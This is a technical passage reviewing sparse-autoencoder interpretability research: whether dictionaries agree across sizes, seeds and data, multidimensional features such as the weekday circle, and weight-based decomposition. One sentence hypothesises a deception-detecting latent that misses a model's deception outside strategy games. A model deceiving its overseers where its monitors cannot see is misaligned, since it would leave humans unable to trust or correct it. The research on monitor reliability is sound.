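*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur et al., 2025) tests these limits on artificial clusters. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs were poor at detecting concepts that had no flat boundary, and Top-K SAEs had large reconstruction errors for concepts with more than $K$ dimensions. The paper's own design, SpaDE, did better in both cases. Its latents respond to the distance between an activation and a learned reference point, and the number of active latents can vary from one text to another. But SpaDE also depends on an assumption that each concept occupies one or more compact regions around such points.

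## Comparing dictionaries across sizes, seeds and training data

If a language model has one true set of features, researchers who train several good dictionaries on its activations should keep finding the same latents, whatever size, random seed or text they choose. They can check this without labels and without first deciding which concepts are basic. The published results seem to conflict, partly because of how the researchers counted. In one study, only 30% of latents reappeared after a change of random seed. In another, about 70% of the latents in a small dictionary had a match in every larger one.

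Agreement between dictionaries is evidence of structure in the activations, but even perfect agreement would not prove that the model uses the shared latents. Two SAEs with the same sparsity penalty could both learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square", because one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two. Showing whether the model computes with the shared latents requires an intervention.

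### When two latents count as the same

The latents in an SAE have no meaningful order, so latent 12 in one dictionary need not correspond to latent 12 in another. Researchers therefore compare the latents' directions by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two features' directions is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most studies count two features as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7. Random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

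But 0.7 is a lenient threshold, since it lets two directions match when they are 46 degrees apart. A "blue square" direction halfway between perpendicular "blue" and "square" directions has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it counts as a match for either, though it would match neither at a threshold of 0.8. A match at 0.7 can therefore pair a compound in one dictionary with one of its parts in another.

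The number of matches also depends on whether several latents can share a partner. If one dictionary contains "blue" and "square" and the other contains only "blue square", nearest-neighbour matching pairs both latents in the first dictionary with "blue square", while one-to-one matching pairs only one of them.

When two dictionaries differ in size, their shared latents make up a different percentage of each. If a dictionary of 4,000 latents and one of 130,000 have 3,000 latents in common, the shared latents are 75% of the small dictionary but about 2% of the large one.

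### Moving latents from a large dictionary into a small one

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They wanted to know whether a larger dictionary contains new information or only finer versions of the smaller one's latents. Their method, SAE stitching, adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error.

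Suppose an activation is $(3, 2)$ and the small SAE reconstructs it as $(3, 0)$, with a squared error of 4. Adding a latent from the large SAE that contributes $(0, 2)$ makes the reconstruction exact. Adding one that contributes $(3, 0)$ changes the reconstruction to $(6, 0)$ and raises the error to 13, because it counts the first component twice. A latent that lowers the error is called novel, and one that raises it is called a reconstruction latent. A reconstruction latent has to replace its counterparts in the small SAE.

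It would take too long to test every combination of latents, so Leask and colleagues classified them by similarity. They called latent $i$ of the larger SAE novel if no latent $j$ of the smaller one came close to it:

$$\max_j\, \cos\big(\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\text{large},\,i},\; \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\text{small},\,j}\big) < \theta$$

They set the similarity threshold $\theta$ to 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after exploring the data. In a GPT-2 comparison, adding latents below the threshold tended to reduce the error and adding those above it tended to increase it, so the classification has some basis beyond similarity. Because the thresholds differ, the proportions of novel latents in the two models aren't directly comparable.

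In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was missing something this latent captures, since its mean error rose from 2.7 on other tokens to 3.3 on tokens where the latent was active, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.2 to 2.5.

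Leask and colleagues moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents. Additions and swaps both lowered the error on average. The swaps also reduced the number of active latents, since the larger dictionaries represented the same information more sparsely.

The novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete. This is compatible with a single true set of features, because a dictionary with too few latents has to leave some out. The reconstruction latents are harder to reconcile with a single true set. Some of them resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square", so the larger dictionary may have combined features instead of dividing them.

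### Taking "Einstein" apart

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of model activations. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE and gave it 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active for each direction.

When the latent for Albert Einstein is decomposed this way, its meta-latents include "scientist", "Germany", "famous person", astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The latent for rugby has meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words that start with R. The latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones and operating systems, but also for Californian cities.

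The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. If the directions were unrelated, four meta-latents per direction could explain only about a tenth of the variance, by a rough estimate, so the latents share a lot of structure. To check whether the meta-latents were meaningful, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

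They conclude that latents in larger SAEs are often not atomic, but this doesn't follow from the decomposition alone. The five-way test was fairly easy because the four wrong candidates were random latents. "Sport" alone would usually be enough to tell rugby from four random topics. The unexplained 44.53% of the variance could contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

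The shared parts may also reflect only that similar concepts have similar directions. Suppose the latents for many scientists all have a similarity of 0.5 with one another. We can then write each direction, at least approximately, as

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{Einstein}} \approx 0.71\,\mathbf{s} + 0.71\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{Einstein}}$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ is common to all of them and $\mathbf{u}$ is specific to one. This works if the model adds a "scientist" feature to each person, but also if it stores each person as a unit and places similar people close together. A meta-SAE would find $\mathbf{s}$ in either case.

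Leask and colleagues also found that the meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse. So combinations of a small dictionary's latents can approximate those of a large one. This doesn't show which latents are more basic, because a broad concept like "scientist" need not be simpler for the model than a specific one like "Einstein".

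Intervening on the parts would give better evidence. In an informal experiment on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, researchers exchanged the latent for Tokyo with the one for Paris, which changed every attribute they tested. Exchanging only some of the meta-latents could change Tokyo's language to French and its currency to the euro without changing its continent to Europe, as expected if the parts were causally separate. But they found these edits by trying every combination of meta-latents for this one pair of cities, and they could not change some combinations of attributes without changing others. One edit that changed Tokyo's country to France used a meta-latent that seemed to represent words ending in "-us".

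### Changing only the random seed

A dictionary's size affects how finely it divides concepts, so dictionaries of different sizes should differ somewhat. Differences between two SAEs of the same size would be more surprising. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights.

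The Hungarian algorithm matched the latents of two SAEs by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. One run compared the encoder directions, which determine when a latent activates, and a second compared the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

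Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it predicted its activations well. This latent's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but any single training run evidently misses some interpretable latents.

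Limited space in the dictionary could explain part of this. If a model has many more features than an SAE has latents, two runs could find different sets of real features. If every feature in one SAE had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other, independently, the chance that eight other SAEs all missed it would be $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one, far more than equal, independent chances would predict.

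So some latents must be much easier to find again than others. There could be a long tail of rare features that appear in few runs, or many of the unshared latents could be accidents of a single run. The latents that activated least often were mostly unshared, which supports a long tail, but a fair number of latents that activated often were unshared too.

The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an $L_1$ penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even when similar numbers of latents were active. Earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can stop. On this view, SAEs trained from different seeds could differ even if a unique best dictionary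 exists.

### Why latents in crowded regions are more stable

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, without training more SAEs, which latents would reappear under a different seed. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each setting. They called a latent stable if its nearest neighbour in each of the other two SAEs had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. After a billion tokens of training, 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and only 3.4% with 256. Most latents in the 256 setting had stopped activating, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

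The best single predictor of stability was neighbour crowding, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one had the higher crowding score 82% of the time. Ranking by how often each latent activated identified the stable one 61% of the time, and combining six such measures did so 87% of the time. The effect of crowding surprised Lim and colleagues, who had expected isolated latents to be more stable because nearby directions in a crowded region could substitute for one another.

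They considered whether the matches were spurious. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) had proposed that different seeds can reproduce the same subspace, so a dictionary might have a direction close to a given latent without containing that latent. Suppose one SAE has latents at 0 and 90 degrees in a plane and another has them at 45 and 135 degrees. Every latent has a match with similarity 0.71, although the two SAEs share no direction.

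To test this, Lim and colleagues compared when the latents activated. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while a latent and its second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions. They also rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves how crowded it is but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted which latents had the closest matches.

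This is good evidence that the stable latents are the same in each SAE. The unstable ones could still describe a common subspace with different directions, so counting matched latents could understate how similar the dictionaries are. Lim and colleagues also acknowledge that every SAE was trained on the data in the same order, which probably made matches easier to find, and that they did not intervene on the model. Matched latents activate on the same text, but they may not have the same effect on the output.

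### Latents that persist in larger dictionaries

The strongest evidence for convergence comes from Peng and colleagues, who tested their theory's prediction that larger dictionaries keep the common features of smaller ones. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each of two embedding models, which convert a whole text into a single vector. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and the number active per text, $k$, rose from 32 in the smallest SAE to 128 in the largest.

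For each smaller dictionary, they looked for a one-to-one matching with every larger one, and called a latent persistent if it had a match in all of them. These are the percentages for three sizes. For the Gemini model, they also trained a second SAE of each size with another seed:

| Latents | Match in another seed (Gemini) | Persistent (Gemini) | Persistent (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
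| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The 70% figure therefore applies to dictionaries with 4,096 latents. When Peng and colleagues matched latents by the correlation of their activations instead of by direction, the figure fell to between 60% and 66%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. But the 2,974 persistent latents in the Gemini dictionary amount to only about 2% of the latents in the largest dictionary. A high figure for small dictionaries shows that the most common features are stable, but it doesn't show whether most latents in a large dictionary are.

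They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while the directions found by PCA had a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%. This is strong evidence that the latents don't merely reflect the choice of text. However, PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because its directions must be perpendicular to one another and can rotate when the amount of variation along them changes slightly. A stricter comparison is with SAEs trained on the same data from two different seeds, whose overlap was 87% for 4,096 latents and 54.5% for 32,768. Changing the text therefore probably removes some matches.

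The theory also predicts that large dictionaries contain both general and specific latents. Peng and colleagues used labelled data on the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. For each category, they picked the latent that detected it best and tested it on new examples. On average, the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents did best at every level, from continents to countries and from kingdoms to genera.

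In the test on cities, Peng and colleagues embedded the question "what country is [city] in" to detect the country. To detect the continent, they had to embed a question that asked for it, because otherwise no dictionary of any size could do so reliably. This is evidence that an SAE can have a latent for a continent, but it doesn't show that the model represents the continent whenever it represents the country. Whether it does matters for deciding if we should expect the two to be separate in RAVEL.

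### How a general latent disappears and returns

In some cases, a general latent got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" activated on words with four different beginnings:

| Latents in the dictionary | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

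Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", latents that combine several atoms. Suppose texts about dogs have the activation $(1, 1, 0)$ and texts about cats have $(1, 0, 1)$, where the entries stand for pet, dog and cat.

- With room for one latent, the best direction is proportional to $(2, 1, 1)$. It is active for both animals, like a general latent for pets.
- With room for two, the SAE can point one latent along $(1, 1, 0)$ and the other along $(1, 0, 1)$. This describes both activations exactly, but there is no longer a latent for pets in general.
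- With room for three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately. It needs all three if the strengths vary, because $(2, 1, 0)$ isn't a multiple of $(1, 1, 0)$.

The real latents looked similar. In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the direction for "ab" was about 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. However, this analysis treats the largest dictionary's latents as atoms, so it can't test whether they are compounds themselves.

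The description with three latents also needs two of them to be active at once, so an SAE that allows only one active latent per text can't use it, however large its dictionary. Peng and colleagues had raised $k$, the number of latents allowed to be active per text, along with dictionary size. When they instead gave the smaller dictionaries the same $k$ of 128 as the largest, the general latent no longer disappeared and returned as size increased. They suggest that feature splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents.

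The return of "starts with a" is therefore weak evidence that size alone restores general latents. The control does support the view that sparsity causes latents to combine. Leask and colleagues give largely the same explanation, although the two studies draw opposite conclusions about SAEs.

Peng and colleagues argue that similar directions cluster because compounds share an atom, as "pet + dog" and "pet + cat" do. In their data, the median similarity between latents for different beginnings with "a" and other letters fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072, although $k$ had also doubled. If Peng and colleagues are right about clusters, the crowded latents that Lim and colleagues found to be the most stable may often be compounds. Training could produce the same compound with every seed, so stability across seeds would not show that a latent is atomic.

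### Why the studies disagree

The studies look less contradictory side by side:

| Study | Activations | Latents | Rule for a match | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | Tokens, GPT-2 Small | 1,536 | Nearest decoder direction in a dictionary half the size | 57% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Tokens, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner for encoder and decoder, one other seed | 42% |
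| Lim and colleagues | Tokens, Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Nearest decoder direction in both other seeds | 64% |
| Peng and colleagues | Whole texts, Gemini | 32,768 | One-to-one decoder match, one other seed | 54.5% |

All of these figures use a threshold of 0.7. The headline figures of 30% and 70% differ partly because one describes a dictionary 32 times larger than the other. For two seeds and 32,768 latents, the figures are much closer, at 42% and 54.5%, and Paulo and Belrose used the stricter rule.

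The kind of activation may explain some of the remaining difference. Peng and colleagues present a theory that gives stronger guarantees for whole texts, which mix topics in many proportions, than for single tokens. With single tokens, an SAE can more easily merge facts such as a token's first letter with other features. They call tests on the residual stream a natural next step.

Sparsity is another candidate, but its effect isn't simple. Leask and colleagues used GPT-2 SAEs with an $L_1$ penalty, and the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 while the dictionary grew 128-fold. According to the theory, these conditions should produce many compounds. But allowing more active latents reduced agreement between seeds in both studies of Pythia. In the embedding models, raising $k$ from 64 to 128 in the dictionary with 32,768 latents lowered persistence for Gemini from 48.5%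 to 39.3%, but raised it slightly for Nemotron. An SAE may have to learn compounds if $k$ is too small, while if $k$ is too large, there may be many equally accurate descriptions it could learn. The best value probably differs between tokens and whole texts.

One experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could train SAEs of the same design on one embedding model's activations for individual tokens and, separately, on its embeddings of whole texts. For each kind of vector, they would test several dictionary sizes and values of $k$, with at least three seeds per combination, and apply all the matching rules to the same dictionaries. If persistence stayed higher for whole texts at every $k$, the kind of activation would explain the difference. If the best $k$ differed between the two kinds, but dictionaries agreed equally well when each kind used its own best $k$, the earlier studies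 differed mainly in sparsity. If the ranking changed with the matching rule, much of the disagreement would come from how the studies counted matching features.

Researchers could also intervene on the token activations with each latent in a matched pair and check whether both latents change the model's output in the same way. None of the four studies does this systematically.

### Keeping general and specific latents together

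Matryoshka SAEs address the problem of disappearing general latents more directly, since each of their nested dictionaries has to reconstruct the activation on its own. In the pet example, if the inner dictionary has room for one latent, the direction proportional to $(2, 1, 1)$ reconstructs a dog text as $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$, with a squared error of 0.5. A pure "pet" direction would reconstruct it as $(1, 0, 0)$, with a squared error of 1. Training therefore favours a latent that is active for all pets, as intended, but its direction also contains some dog and some cat, so switching it off would remove more than the general concept.

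*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) summarises the SAEBench results for Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs, and their scores for probing and for removing concepts held up or improved as the dictionary grew. But their latents can still be redundant or composite, and the training doesn't ensure that different runs find the same ones.

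To find a reusable set of latents, Martin-Linares and Ling repeatedly trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. After each run, they estimated how much each latent in the smallest dictionary affected the model's next-token prediction, and kept the smallest group that accounted for 90% of the total effect. They copied this group's encoder directions into the next SAE, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch. After seven cycles, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections. New SAEs built around these latents did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench tests.

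This selection has an advantage over matching directions because it is based on how the latents affect the model's predictions. But the 197 latents weren't rediscovered independently, since each cycle got its core from the previous one. They also make up only about 0.3% of the dictionary.

Matryoshka SAEs are similarly difficult to use as evidence about the model. The researcher chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and the loss rewards general latents in the small ones. These latents are useful for detecting broad concepts, but they are weaker evidence that the model has a general feature than they would be in an SAE whose loss doesn't reward them. Peng and colleagues expect large SAEs with a suitable $k$ to contain both general and specific latents without nesting.

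## Concepts that may not be single directions

The dictionary comparisons matched one direction with another. If a model represents a concept as a plane or a curve, two dictionaries could describe it equally well with different latents, and neither would have a single latent for the whole concept.

### The circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small and the open model Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. If Monday is at $(1, 0)$ and each day is a seventh of a turn further on, Tuesday is at $(0.62, 0.78)$ and Sunday at $(0.62, -0.78)$. Moving forward two days is then a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day.

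A list of seven separate weekdays loses this order, since shuffling the days wouldn't change the list. Listing the two axes instead leaves out the fact that the coordinates can't vary freely. If the first coordinate is 0.62, the day must be Tuesday or Sunday. Replacing Monday's second coordinate with Tuesday's produces $(1, 0.78)$, which is not on the circle and doesn't represent a day.

Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, that are either statistically independent or belong to features that never occur together. A feature for dog breeds with one direction per breed is reducible in the second way. If no rotation and shift works, the feature is irreducible. Real activations never fit exactly, so they use two scores:

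$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(\mathbf{a}; \mathbf{b}), \qquad M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\, c}\; P\Big(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c)^2]}\Big)$$

The separability index $S$ is the lowest mutual information, in bits, between the two parts of a feature under any rotation. The mixture index $M$ is the largest share of points that fits in a thin straight band. An irreducible feature has a high $S$ and a low $M$. The weekdays in GPT-2 had an $S$ of 0.95 and an $M$ of 0.48. Among 1,000 groups of SAE latents ranked by a combination of the two scores, weekdays came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th.

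An $M$ of 0.48 isn't especially low. If each day of the week were a single point, a line through any two of them would contain two sevenths of the points, and the circle would arguably be reducible under the strict definition. But Mistral's circle seems to be continuous, which supports calling it irreducible. The model's activations for "very late on Monday" are shifted towards Tuesday.

Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping SAE latents with similar directions. Training can favor using many latents for one circle because this lowers the total strength needed to describe each point. A single latent can describe Tuesday at a strength of 1, while latents along the two axes would need a total of $0.62 + 0.78 = 1.40$.

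To test whether models use the circle of weekdays, researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so having the circle doesn't mean that a model can compute with it.

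Engels and colleagues also compared a discovered feature with a supervised one. At layer 8 of Mistral, a probe trained directly on the activations worked slightly better than one restricted to the plane from the SAE, with average logit differences of −2.58 and −2.01 (lower is better). When they applied both to layer 6, the probe restricted to the SAE plane still reached −2.32, while the directly trained probe had almost no effect. They found few other interpretable features of this kind and don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

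### Could latitude and longitude be one object?

A joint object might explain why the methods tested on RAVEL had trouble separating latitude from longitude. This is only a hypothesis. Suppose a model stores a city with latitude $\phi$ and longitude $\lambda$ as a point on a globe:

$$(\cos\phi\cos\lambda,\; \cos\phi\sin\lambda,\; \sin\phi)$$

Quito, on the equator at 78° west, is at $(0.21, -0.98, 0)$. Oslo, at 60° north and 11° east, is at $(0.49, 0.10, 0.87)$. The first two coordinates determine the longitude, so we might try to give Quito Oslo's longitude by copying them, which gives $(0.49, 0.10, 0)$. But these two coordinates now have a combined length of 0.5, as they would for a city at 60° north, while the third still has its value for the equator. Later layers could easily output the wrong latitude. Changing only the longitude should give $(0.98, 0.19, 0)$, which this swap can't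 produce. Using a method limited to linear subspaces, we would conclude that latitude and longitude are entangled, although on the globe each can change without the other.

There is evidence against this hypothesis. Engels and colleagues themselves give latitude and longitude as a natural example of a separable pair, and earlier studies found a direction for each.

Researchers could test whether a model represents latitude and longitude together as a single object by fitting a globe to the activations of some cities, then moving the activations of other cities along the globe's lines of constant latitude. If only the longitude in the model's answers changed, that would support the hypothesis. A curved map can fit more patterns than a subspace can, so the test would also need a control with a randomly initialised model.

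### Curves and surfaces in SAEs

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend this idea to manifolds, which are smooth shapes such as circles and the surfaces of spheres. They treat an activation as a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds in the active set $A$:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i \in A} \mathbf{f}_i(m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, such as a day of the week, and $\mathbf{f}_i$ maps it into activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray, this is the ordinary linear representation hypothesis.

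Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if a small fixed group of latents accurately reconstructs every point on it. The group can have at most as many latents as there are dimensions in the smallest flat space containing the manifold, so the limit for a circle is two. Because latents can't be negative, two are enough only if the circle lies to one side of the origin, such as a circle of radius 1 around $(2, 2)$. An SAE that doesn't capture the manifold tiles it, using different latents for different regions. If these latents overlap heavily and no small group covers the whole shape, Bhalla and colleagues call the result dilution.

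The first experiment used SAEs with 512 latents, trained on artificial activations made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active at once. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer could be active, and the shapes were diluted when more could.

In Llama-3.1 8B, they found smooth curves for concepts such as temperature, age and colour by varying one word in a template. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones changed the model's output probabilities smoothly. They then trained SAEs of five designs on the model and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added the most useful latents one at a time. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's dimensions,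 which showed that the SAEs had diluted the manifold across many latents. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which activated every ten years, and others for the decade.

If these results are typical, counting latents is a poor way to count concepts. The number of latents for weekdays would depend on the SAE's size and sparsity, and a latent for Tuesday might represent part of a curve rather than a basic concept or a combination of concepts.

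Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains why SAEs trained from different seeds disagree, since many tilings can cover the same shape. This explanation doesn't work well for circles, because two SAEs that each place four evenly spaced latents around a circle would still match at the usual threshold of 0.7, no matter how the latents were rotated. The explanation would need surfaces with more dimensions, or uneven tilings.

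To recover whole manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues group latents by whether one latent's activity makes another's more or less likely, after allowing for how often each is active. This clearly separated the latents for colours, days and temperatures, but grouping by direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not. The comparison used only three latents per concept. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has instead built a featurizer that learns larger units from the start by dividing activations into subspaces. The company reports that most concepts in the vision models it studied are multidimensional.

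### Elephants and their attributes

Another argument is that every feature is a single direction, but the features don't have to add up to the activation. For example, a model might store a thousand animals in 50 dimensions, which stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal would be a particular mixture of attributes. Circuits that store facts about elephants would read along the elephant direction, while circuits that predict who will have an allergic reaction would read along the furriness direction.

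A version with two attributes and four animals shows the problem. Zero is the average for each attribute.

| Animal | Size | Furriness |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Rabbit | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Bear | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Naked mole-rat | −0.6 | −0.8 |

We can describe the elephant's activation as 1 times "elephant", or as 0.8 times "size" minus 0.6 times "furriness". A dictionary that included both descriptions at full strength would give $(1.6, -1.2)$, twice the actual activation. Halving the strengths corrects the total, but then "elephant" has a strength of 0.5 in the dictionary, while the circuit that uses it reads 1. In the terms of *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the animals and the attributes are all linearly accessible, but the activation is not the sum of all of them.

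An SAE would probably learn a latent for each animal, because it could then represent an elephant with one active latent instead of 50 attribute latents. The circuits for facts about elephants would then look simple, but a circuit that uses size would connect to all thousand animal latents. Using attribute latents instead would make the size circuit look simpler and the elephant circuits more complicated.

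Critics reply that "elephant" in this model is only a common combination of attributes, so a dictionary that lists it makes the same mistake as one that lists "blue square". The small example supports them. If we reverse the elephant's size, its activation becomes $(-0.8, -0.6)$. Its dot product with the elephant direction falls from 1 to −0.28, while its dot product with the naked mole-rat direction is 0.96. The model could not represent a tiny elephant, because it represents an elephant only through its attributes.

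This objection weakens as the number of attributes grows. If 50 attributes contribute equally, reversing one lowers the dot product only from 1 to 0.96, so circuits that store facts about elephants would still respond. But the critics are right that nobody could change all the attributes without also changing "elephant". "Elephant" would therefore not be causally atomic, even though the model computed with it. To find out whether a real model works like this, one would have to examine what its weights respond to.

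### Features that the weights reveal

*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes that a true feature should be recognisable from the model's weights. In toy models of superposition, the weights clearly line up with the features. The proposed test for a language model uses five real SAE latents and five made-up ones with similar properties. Someone with the weights and perhaps a single prompt, but no dataset, should be able to tell which are real.

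The concern behind this test is that an SAE's latents may reflect its training text instead of the model. Suppose the SAE's training text includes Wikipedia but the model's training data did not. The SAE may learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax because that syntax is common in its training text, even though nothing in the model's training favored a dedicated direction for it.

A mismatch between an SAE's latents and the features a model computes with could affect safety monitoring. In one hypothetical case, an SAE trained on a model playing strategy games has a latent for strategic deception, but the model computes with a broader feature for power dynamics. A monitor based on the latent could miss deception outside the games.

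However, a latent that fails the test might still be relevant to the model. The Wikipedia latent could combine features that the model uses, such as those for brackets and dates.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for the units in the weights directly. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce a version called VPD, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, or subcomponents:

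$$\mathbf{W} \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^\top$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads the activation along $\mathbf{v}_c$ and writes the result along $\mathbf{u}_c$. One subcomponent can read "elephant" and another can read "size" because the subcomponents must sum to the weights, not to the activation.

A matrix can be divided in many ways, though. Let $\mathbf{e}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the directions for elephant, bear and size in the small example. Since $\mathbf{s} = 0.8\,\mathbf{e} + 0.6\,\mathbf{b}$,

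$$\mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{e}^\top + \mathbf{u}_2\mathbf{s}^\top = (\mathbf{u}_1 + 0.8\,\mathbf{u}_2)\,\mathbf{e}^\top + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}_2\mathbf{b}^\top$$

Both sides have the same matrix, but the left has a circuit for elephants and one for size, while the right has one subcomponent for elephants and one for bears.

VPD searches for a decomposition in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible, and switching off any combination of the others, fully or partly, does not change the model's output. A second network estimates which subcomponents are necessary. Training tests these estimates by switching off random combinations and adversarial ones, which an optimiser selects to change the output as much as possible.

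In the small example, these requirements would lead VPD to the wrong decomposition. An elephant needs two subcomponents in the left decomposition but only one in the right, so VPD would merge the two circuits. A penalty on active units can therefore produce compounds in the weights as well as in activations.

The second requirement prevents a similar mistake when a thousand animals are spread evenly over 50 dimensions. Suppose VPD divided the size circuit into one subcomponent per animal, each giving the right output for its own animal. Because the animals' directions overlap, switching on all the subcomponents would make the output about 20 times too large.

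Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed in use, and each token needed 205 on average. When they varied the number allowed from half to four times the original, the number in use, by a slightly different count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, used more latents whenever more were available. The stable count suggests that the researcher's choice of dictionary size does not determine how finely VPD divides the model, though different runs may still find different units.

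The decomposition is still far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the necessary subcomponents, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition was somewhat robust to adversarial combinations found in 20 optimisation steps, but not to those found in 160. The researchers don't yet know how much robustness a faithful decomposition needs. They also edited one subcomponent to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but a small update trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and they acknowledge that they picked a favourable case.

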